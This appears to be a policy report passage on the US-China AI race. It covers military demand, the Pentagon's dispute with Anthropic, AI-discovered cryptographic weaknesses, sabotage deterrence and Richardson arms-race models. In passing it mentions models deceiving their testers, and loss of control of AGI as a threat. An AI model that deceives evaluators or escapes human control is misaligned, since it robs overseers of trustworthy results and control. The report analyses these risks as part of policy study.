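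Defences against distillation can have the same effect on a smaller scale. An outside researcher who wants to check whether a model's reasoning is honest learns less from a summary of that reasoning than from the full text. If a company quietly degrades its answers to users who behave like distillers, a safety researcher who sends thousands of similar questions may get bad data without knowing it.

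### Can a state guard weights and still be open about risk?

Companies can largely share safety findings without helping rivals build better models. Weights and training methods would give a rival that help, but a report that a model deceived its testers, or that a particular safety method failed, mostly helps the rival avoid the same mistake. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Both companies withheld the methods, which shows that a company can disclose a capability without explaining how to reproduce the result.

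News about capabilities is harder to share safely than news about safety failures. OpenAI kept its training method for o1 secret, but competitors still learned from the release which direction was worth pursuing. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, making every team's capability public can also increase the danger. A government worried about both problems could publish safety failures and incidents freely but say less about exactly how capable its newest models are.

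Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months that can cover models it uses only internally, but Williams and Freund point out that the company largely judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The Chinese government has even less reason than the American public to trust such a report.

The United States can currently assess Chinese models more directly than China can assess American ones. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 directly, and anyone with enough chips can study a Chinese model once its developer releases the weights. The strongest American models are closed, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. If the Chinese government used its new export controls to keep the best Chinese models at home, American developers would lose little technical help, but the US government would lose its most reliable evidence of China's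 progress.

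## How does military and intelligence interest change the pace?

Military interest has so far done little to speed up AI research, because companies and their customers spend far more on frontier models than armed forces do. It has done more to weaken caution and raise the stakes. The Pentagon wants new models quickly and with few restrictions, and every discovery with military value gives both governments more reason to fear coming second.

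### How armed forces can speed up a race

Military money matters most when a technology has few other buyers. According to the economist John Tilton's figures, the American government bought practically every integrated circuit made in 1962, mainly for missiles and spacecraft. Prices then fell until civilian companies could afford the chips. AI developers already have plenty of civilian customers, so they depend much less on military money.

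Governments can also speed up permits, require suppliers to serve one project before all others, or direct a company's work themselves.

If AGI would give the winner a military advantage, coming second is also worse. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this counts as greater enmity, which usually means the leader can take fewer precautions. A belief that the rival would use AGI as a weapon is enough to produce this effect, even without military funding.

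### The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains the most ambitious American proposal. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for US defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, so a project with this rating would get chips and electrical equipment sooner, while other buyers would wait longer.

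Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said most people would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. He had urged the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time. A government that reasons this way will race even when the evidence about its rival is reassuring, because that evidence could be wrong.

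In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Gibbons thinks comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that a president decides whether to launch a nuclear weapon, while a company's chief executive decides whether to release a model that millions of people can use or misuse.

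Two years after the commission's report, Congress had not set up an AGI programme of this kind. The nearest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump's order of November 2025 compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But the mission applies AI to scientific problems and does not aim to build AGI first. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) set out the mission's first priorities in February. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects by July. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested that much roughly every two days in the third quarter.

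A true AGI project could do more by pooling the companies' compute. By the AI Futures Project's figures, a merger with OpenAI would give Google's researchers about 50% more compute. At the growth rates in the lead formula, they would reach a given capability only about seven weeks sooner. The merger might affect caution more than speed. A merged project would have no close American rival, and so one less reason to cut corners, but a public sprint could also lead Beijing to start its own.

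### What the Pentagon wants

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, mostly wants to use AI that companies have already built. In the strategy that the Department of War (2026) adopted on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Hegseth ordered officials to make the newest models available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and to treat this as a main criterion when buying models. A new board meets monthly to remove obstacles, which Hegseth said could include testing and certification, and it can waive any requirement not set by law.

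Hegseth also wrote in the order that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not say whether "alignment" referred to an AI system's goals or to agreement among officials. Either way, he was telling staff to accept more risk for the sake of speed.

The strategy includes seven leading projects. One tests new ways of fighting with and against AI, another develops agents that help plan campaigns and carry out attacks, and a third gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that this was the department's third such strategy in four years, which suggests adoption has been slower than Pentagon leaders wanted.

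In its 2027 budget, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, which buys and develops drones, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense (2026). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the Pentagon requested another $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, of which $46 billion would go to a "sovereign AI arsenal" over several years. Even if the Pentagon spent all $46 billion on compute in one year, that would be only about 6% of what the four big technology companies expect to invest in 2026.

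Congress may never provide much of this money. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* includes $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy in a $350 billion request outside the ordinary budget. Leading Republicans in Congress have played down the chances of the separate bill that would fund it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the requested items, about a fifth of the $350 billion, into the ordinary budget and emphasises missiles, drones and air defence.

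The US armed forces are also short of money for ordinary AI software. In June 2026, Trump issued two directives ordering the government and the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that an $87.6 billion emergency request later that month contained no dedicated funding for the software. The armed forces usually buy it from the accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the war with Iran had drained those accounts. Lackey's company sells such software and would benefit from the extra money, but the shortage is a reason not to treat a presidential order as evidence of spending.

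### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's January strategy also required new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The new requirement conflicted with Anthropic's request for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

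In February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to drop its conditions. According to press reports, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct private companies for national defence. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label the US government had previously used for foreign companies. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline.

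The courts have disagreed about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

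The dispute does not seem to have slowed Anthropic, whose contract was worth at most about 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The dispute may still make the race less careful, because other developers have seen that the government can punish a company for limiting how its models are used, and that a rival will quickly take its place. The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to any developer that keeps control of a model after selling access to it, which gives the Pentagon a reason to want models it can run and modify itself.

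### China's armed forces and AI

Chinese military writers describe three stages of modern war. Mechanised war depends on tanks, ships and aircraft, and "informatised" war depends on the networks that connect them. In "intelligentised" war, AI helps commanders decide faster than their opponents and lets machines act with less human control. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". This doctrine calls for wide use of AI in the armed forces but does not require AGI.

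*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. Autonomous vehicles were the largest category, and other contracts covered surveillance, maintenance and electronic warfare. It estimated that China's armed forces spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is old and excludes secret purchases.

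A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covered 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts, about three-quarters reported no state ownership, although state-owned defence groups and research institutes remained important. China's armed forces can therefore draw on a large civilian industry, as the Pentagon does.

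Evidence of the Chinese military's ties to leading AI developers is more disputed. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, which it accused of helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu rejected the accusation. In June 2025 Reuters reported that an American official had accused DeepSeek of supporting military and intelligence operations, and had counted more than 150 references to the company in military procurement records. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and build a product with them, so these references are weak evidence that the company cooperates with the military. They are better evidence that the armed forces want general models as well as drones. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University, for example, said they had used DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds.

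### Do armies mostly want narrow tools?

Much military AI contributes little to AGI. A drone has to recognise objects and steer using a small chip, often without an internet connection, so a larger language model would be of little use. Most contracts in the CSET studies and the Pentagon's largest autonomy request fit this description.

General models are useful for planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations, and demand for them is growing in both countries. But armed forces mainly buy or download models that companies developed for other customers. Hegseth's 30-day rule illustrates this, since the Pentagon would still have to wait for a public release. This demand gives developers some extra revenue but doesn't determine when the next model arrives.

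Military demand can slow frontier research when chips are scarce. China's developers are already short of compute, and each chip the armed forces use for surveillance or planning cannot be used to train models. Military work can also drive away staff. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage.

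The view that military interest adds little to the pace fits the evidence about spending. It would be wrong if an army paid for frontier training runs itself, or if a government put companies' compute under military control. It also largely leaves out governments' fear of losing the race. A general model never meant for military use could lead to a discovery that changes what a government thinks it would lose by coming second.

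### What happens when AI finds weaknesses in codes

Cryptographic discoveries in November and December 2026 show how this can happen. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve certain lattice problems much faster than known methods.

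A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm does not break the new American encryption standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue adopting the standards.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or reveal the methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They also said that the weaknesses did not affect newer cryptographic standards, and that they would switch to those standards earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027.

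On 2 December, before the announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

Such findings attract intelligence agencies because a weakness is most valuable while few people know about it. An agency that can break a code may be able to read a rival's messages, including old ones it has stored. Once the rival learns of the weakness, it can change its codes. The NSA also has to protect American communications, so it has reasons both to exploit a weakness and to help fix it. In this case the public warnings suggest that protection came first, though they don't rule out exploitation in the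 meantime.

The same incentives apply in Beijing. Chinese developers are three to nine months behind and now know that these weaknesses exist, so one of them could plausibly find them in 2027. It would probably have to tell its government, because China has required technology suppliers since 2021 to report newly discovered security flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours.

This gives both governments a concrete reason to value a lead of a few months, and a stronger one than speculation about superintelligence. But the advantage shrinks as networks adopt new codes, so it falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage. It is too early to know whether the findings have changed either country's plans.

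American intelligence officials already had a leading role in AI policy. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new federal task force on AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). One of the task force's aims is to keep the United States ahead. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as well as the heads of the consumer protection and federal personnel agencies.

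### Would a rival sabotage an AGI project?

A state that feared a rival's AI enough might try to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this threat could keep either country from bidding for dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

If an American project came close to superintelligence, China would have a strong motive to intervene, because it would expect to suffer whether the Americans kept control of the system and dominated everyone else or lost control and caused a disaster. It could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack a data centre's power or cooling, and finally fire missiles at the building. American leaders who foresaw this would not begin a sprint to superintelligence. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that sabotage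 is easy enough for this deterrent to exist already, and recommends that governments make it more stable by clarifying what would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities.

China would have to know when to act. An intelligence explosion might begin with a better algorithm in an existing data centre, which a satellite could not see. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a state could miss a real breakthrough, or could attack in response to a false alarm. Supporters of deterrence can reply that an uncertain threat still works, since a leader who does not know where the limit is may stay well below it. But the threat gives a country no reason to slow down if it expects to be attacked either way.

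Another difficulty is that successful sabotage only delays the target, because copies of the model may survive at other sites. The delay could also lead developers to take fewer precautions. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and full precautions would take ten months. If sabotage sets it back three months, its lead falls to five. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster then rises from 20% to 50%, because the American developer has time for fewer precautions.

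Sabotage could also lead to war. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observes that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might remain covert, so the victim could not credibly threaten to punish them. An attacker might therefore be more willing to take the risk. The victim might mistake an ordinary software failure for an attack and retaliate. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) also argues that a sprint could start a war.

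### Would the threat slow the race or hide it?

Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a discouraging precedent for attacks on AI projects. Before the bombing, Iraq had kept open the option of building a nuclear bomb but had no firm programme to do so. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme with more money and people. A country that feared attacks on its AI projects might likewise spread them over several sites, put them underground and stop telling outsiders about its progress.

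Hiding an AI project would slow it somewhat. Data centres are hard to hide because they need large amounts of power and cooling, which is how analysts were able to study Huawei's site at Horinger from space. Splitting the training of a model across distant sites could make a project harder to spot, but it is less efficient than training in one place. Secrecy would also give the rival more reason to assume the worst. The threat of attack is likely to slow the race only if a country can prove that it has stopped and can trust its rival not to attack afterwards.

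There is no public evidence that either government has held back its developers for fear of sabotage. Companies are still openly building enormous data centres, so their leaders evidently don't expect an attack soon. This could change if AI research accelerated sharply. CNAS has already advised Washington to rehearse an intervention against a Chinese AGI project, and Chinese planners who read that advice may decide they need to prepare for one.

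### What the understanding on military decisions limits

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 concerns the use of military AI, not its development. AsiaOne reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent described it in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would leave armed forces much freer to automate smaller attacks. Neither version defines involvement, so a commander who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds would count as involved, as would one who studies a single target for an hour.

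The new understanding goes further than a November 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding could reduce one pressure to hurry, because a country that expects its rival to keep people in command has less need to automate its own decisions. But Bessent did not describe any way to check compliance, and software that waits for human approval can be altered to act without it.

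The Pentagon's plans for AI agents could continue under these terms as long as a person approved major attacks. Bessent also said that competition would not affect the understanding, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Washington agreed with Beijing on a principle close to one of the limits that Anthropic had sought and Washington had rejected. A contract would have given Anthropic some power to enforce that limit, while the understanding leaves each government to judge its own conduct.

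## How does each side's view of the other's progress change its own pace?

The United States sped up its nuclear programme during the Second World War and again in the late 1950s because it overestimated an enemy. In AI, news about the other side has so far changed prices, trade policy and speeches more than the pace of research.

### The security dilemma

Two countries can end up in a race that neither wants. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that this happens because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but a navy strong enough to do that could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. Germany therefore had reason to fear the navy even if Britain wanted only to keep what it had.

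Jervis compares cooperation between countries to a hunt in which a group can trap a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each hunter would rather share the stag than catch a rabbit alone, but one who suspects that someone else will leave has a reason to leave first. Similarly, Washington and Beijing could both prefer to develop AI slowly and carefully and still race, because neither can be sure that the other will hold back.

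The main driver of the dilemma is the fear of being exploited, which depends on how much a state would lose by holding back alone. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country could safely let the Soviet Union take the lead for a while, but supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". People who disagree about racing to AGI likewise often disagree about whether the country that came second could recover.

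The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not realise that they frighten others. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that any country that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. Someone who reasons like this will treat a rival's alarm as proof that the rival has bad intentions. Jervis also warns of the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler was an insecure statesman with limited grievances, and tried to reassure him when they should have tried to stop him.

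### Does the dilemma apply to AGI?

According to Jervis, the security dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defence and when preparations for defence look like preparations for attack. Each condition may or may not hold, so there are four possible situations.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Most dangerous: arms races are likely, and each side is tempted to strike first | A dilemma remains, but both sides can often be safe |
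| Preparations look different | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can recognise each other and get some warning | Safest |

Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter more than which one actually does. Before 1914, European governments thought a quick offensive would win a war, so they armed heavily and prepared to mobilise first. During the war, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks Europe would have been in the safest of the four situations if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had.

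Nobody knows whether AGI would make attack easier. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI could help attackers invent biological weapons, and others who expect espionage to cancel any advantage. Jervis argues that nuclear weapons have much the same effect as a strong defence, because an attacker expects destruction in return. A country that can still retaliate does not need to match everything its rival builds. AGI would bring back the full security dilemma only if it threatened that ability to retaliate, which so far is a fear about future systems.

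The other condition, that offensive and defensive capabilities are hard to tell apart, clearly holds. A fort cannot be used to invade a neighbour, but a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner either repair or exploit them. A data centre looks the same from outside whatever its computers are doing. A few measures, such as switching to stronger encryption, are almost purely defensive, but building a more capable general model is not. Jervis points out that a peaceful state can usually relax when an attack would take long and visible preparation. With AI there would be little such warning, since a company could turn an existing model to military use without building anything new.

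According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), most scholars accept that there could be an arms race in military applications of AI, but they do not call the whole competition one because AI also has many peaceful uses. A new Chinese data centre is therefore much weaker evidence of hostile plans than a new missile base would be. An official who is already suspicious of China could still interpret it as part of a race.

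### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described arms races with two equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews a century of work on them. If x is one country's effort and y is the other's, then

rate of change of x = a × y − m × x + g

rate of change of y = b × x − n × y + h

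The numbers a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to its rival's effort, and m and n measure how much the cost of its own effort holds it back. The numbers g and h stand for the effort each country would make even if its rival did nothing. Richardson called this grievance, but for AI we can read it as ambition.

Suppose that the two countries are identical, with m = n = 1 and g = h = 1. Effort stops changing when each country's level E satisfies E = a × E + 1, which gives

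E = 1 / (1 − a)

If a = b = 0.5, effort settles at 2. If each country overestimates its rival's effort by 50%, the effect is the same as raising a and b to 0.75, and effort settles at 4. Effort doubles on both sides because each country reacts to an increase that its own mistake helped to cause. If each thinks its rival is working twice as hard as it is, a and b are in effect 1, and effort grows without limit.

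Both countries increase their effort even if only one overestimates the other. If the first country overestimates its rival's effort by half and the rival judges correctly, the first country's effort settles at 2.8 and the rival's at 2.4.

Even countries that would both prefer to do less can end up racing. Suppose that g = h = −1, but that they react very strongly to each other, with a = b = 1.5. If both start with an effort below 2, their efforts fall to zero. If both start above 2, their efforts grow without limit, so a single false alarm that pushed them past 2 could start a race between two peaceful countries. Richardson suspected that this was common. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quote his view that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness".

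The feedback is weak, however, when countries hardly react to each other. If a = b = 0.1, effort settles at 1.11, and overestimating the rival by half raises it by only 6%, to 1.18. American AI may be closer to this case because its companies compete mostly with one another. Most of their effort therefore belongs in g, and a mistaken belief about China would change the total only a little.

### How far to trust the equations

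Richardson tested the model on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increase grew from £5.6 million to £50.3 million, almost exactly in step with total spending, as the equations predict. But the test used only four data points, and Smith notes that spending can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, such as pressure from arms manufacturers. Later studies found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to follow one from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers.

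The model also leaves out much of what matters for AGI. It has no finish line, no prize for coming first and no way for a follower to copy the leader. It treats effort as a single quantity, so it doesn't separate buying more chips from dropping safety tests. The countries in it don't plan ahead or negotiate. Richardson said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

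Countries may also react to the gap between themselves and their rival rather than to the rival's total effort. In this version, which Richardson considered, the race always settles down, but misperception still matters. If identical countries with the same costs and ambition react to the gap with a strength of 1, each settles at an effort of 1 when both see correctly, and at 2 when both overestimate the other's effort by half. The exact numbers mean little, but in both versions a moderate mistake has a large effect if each side reacts strongly to the other.

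### Two false alarms

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project believed Germany was ahead. But by 1942, the year the American project began in earnest, the German army had concluded that it could not build a bomb in time to affect the war. German physicists continued their work on a small scale and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

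A mistaken view of Germany's progress sped up American work on the atomic bomb. Fear of Germany was the main reason the United States started the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but almost everyone else stayed, and the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the project had other purposes, including the war with Japan, and learning that Germany had no bomb had not slowed it down.

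American fears of a missile gap began after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. U-2 spy planes had found no sign of a large deployment, but President Eisenhower kept the flights secret. By September 1961, after the first spy satellites had returned photographs, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 missiles. The Soviet Union actually had about four, fewer than the United States.

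Again the correction came too late to undo the reaction. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but in March Kennedy asked Congress for money to double Minuteman production capacity. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Domestic politics and the wish for a secure deterrent also contributed, so we can't attribute all of them to the false alarm.

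In both cases, officials had little direct evidence and assumed the worst. The programmes they started then gained supporters and new purposes. An American AGI project that began because of a mistaken report about China would probably be just as hard to stop.

### How the United States reacted to DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. Investors feared that if a Chinese company could build such a model cheaply, customers would need fewer chips. Many had seen a figure of $5.6 million for training V3, the model on which R1 was based. DeepSeek had said this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. By June Nvidia's shares had reached a new record.

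American officials mostly responded with warnings and restrictions. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek's products, and Texas banned them from state devices. The block on Nvidia's H20 chip followed in April. But according to The Cairo Review, supporters of chip controls saw the H20 as the last gap in the hardware controls, so they might have wanted the block even without R1.

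Company plans changed less than the headlines suggested. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of spending on data centres on 3 January, before DeepSeek released R1. Meta announced up to $65 billion on 24 January, before the market fell. In early February Google announced about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. DeepSeek may have strengthened their resolve, but companies do not usually draw up budgets of that size in two weeks. The clearest effects were on products. OpenAI cut a price, brought forward some releases and later published open-weight models.

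By May the alarm had faded in at least one laboratory. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people had exaggerated DeepSeek's abilities, and that it might become a closer competitor if it had as much compute as it wanted. His assessment supports the strict chip controls that Anthropic wants, but the initial reaction was partly mistaken, because people confused the cost of one training run with the cost of building a frontier laboratory.

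Rhetoric about a race can make development less careful without making it faster. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), this rhetoric helps companies argue against regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle".

### How China reacted to chip controls and talk of dominance

The clearest change of pace in China has been in chips. In May 2024, 19 months after the first broad American export controls, China set up a state fund of 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) for its semiconductor industry, roughly as much as its two predecessors combined. The controls only partly explain this, since the first of those funds dates from 2014 and Beijing made self-sufficiency in chips a goal long before the controls. But the controls gave Chinese companies that had preferred Nvidia a strong reason to buy from Huawei, which government money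 alone had not done.

China retaliated in December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules, by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in chips and weapons. In 2025 China also restricted exports of rare earths. These measures can slow American industry, but they don't speed up Chinese AI research.

China has responded to American talk of dominance mainly with words. In July 2025 the US AI Action Plan set the aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation at a conference in Shanghai. China's AI Plus document of August was mainly about adoption, and its five-year plan of March 2026 mentioned general AI in only one clause. If the American aim had led Chinese leaders to race to build general AI, those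 documents would have been natural places to say so, although a secret decision would not appear in them.

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, argues in The Cairo Review that the race is becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. He thinks that whether Beijing or Washington believes the other is ahead could matter more than which is actually ahead. If Chinese leaders thought that American companies were close to AGI, they might even move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips those companies use.

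### An American call to slow down, as read in China

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk supported him. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them.

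Chinese commentators concentrated on the second request. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chinese experts interviewed for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) saw no real disagreement between Amodei and the American politicians who rejected a pause. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said the American companies all wanted others to slow down while they kept going themselves.

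This reading is partly right. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's hope that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". His plan depends on that wider lead. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. The United States would therefore have to hold China back first to gain time for caution.

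This is almost a pure security dilemma. An American can see the longer lead as a margin of safety, while a Chinese official who expects the United States to use that lead to dominate sees a threat. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". But the Chinese commentators go too far when they dismiss the safety concerns as a pretext. Amodei also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would eventually require cooperation with China, which would make little sense if his only aim were to exclude it.

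Neither the essay nor the response is good evidence that either country changed its pace. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) points out that the same American companies were still adding compute and preparing new models. They might have gone faster without the concerns Amodei described, but outsiders cannot know. Within two days of the essay, Trump had rejected calls to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Xi agreed to a channel for AI incidents later that month despite the hostile Chinese articles, and nobody has linked a Chinese research programme to the essay.

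Even if American companies did slow down, Chinese officials might regard the slowdown as a trick. They would then not lower their estimate of American effort, so they would have no reason to reduce their own. American companies would need to give some proof that they had slowed, and that proof would be more convincing if the United States did not impose new restrictions on China at the same time.

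### Would better information calm the race?

Better information helps most when each side is willing to hold back as long as the other does. Jervis argues that inspection can then relieve immediate fears and give warning of later dangers, though it cannot guarantee that a rival will stay peaceful. If each country in the symmetric example learned that it had overestimated the other by half, effort would fall from 4 to 2.

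By the same arithmetic, if each country sees only half of its rival's effort, effort settles at 1.33, then rises to 2 when both learn the truth. Jervis thinks ignorance made the 1950s less dangerous. Both superpowers relied on bombers and missiles that a surprise attack could destroy, and he argues that their leaders would have felt more pressure to strike first if they had fully understood this. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing that a rival is close can also lead a team to take fewer precautions.

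Correcting one side's mistake about its rival can also alarm the rival. In October 1961 the American government announced that it had much stronger nuclear forces than the Soviet Union. The announcement ended American fears of a Soviet lead in missiles, but it also exposed Soviet weakness. Some historians think this was one reason Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year.

In AI, information about a rival's intentions can have a different effect from information about its capabilities. By late 2026, the public evidence was fairly reassuring about China's intentions, since the country had no visible national AGI project, but less reassuring about its capabilities, since Chinese models were only three to nine months behind American ones. An American official who learned both facts could reasonably worry less about China's plans and more about how quickly it could catch up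 if those plans changed.

Information that the other side was really sprinting would alarm each country most. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that China would probably notice if the United States came close to superintelligence, because it could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements, and recruit spies. Better monitoring would make discovery more likely, which could provoke sabotage or deter the sprint in the first place.

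AI may make reliable information harder to get. Rendall and colleagues warn that in a crisis officials could face huge amounts of machine-generated data, some of it fabricated by a third party that wanted the two countries to clash. A forged report of a Chinese breakthrough would be hard to disprove quickly, particularly if companies on both sides kept their best models secret.

Countries can also try to show what they intend, but this is difficult when the same technology serves for attack and defence. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) finds that a state can reveal peaceful motives without endangering itself only if attack and defence can be told apart and neither has the advantage. Frontier AI does not meet the first condition. A government that wanted to convince its rival would therefore have to accept some risk, for example by letting foreign inspectors count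 the chips in its largest data centres. The count would not reveal what the chips were doing, but it would limit how much secret work the rival might suspect.

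## Is the race inevitable?

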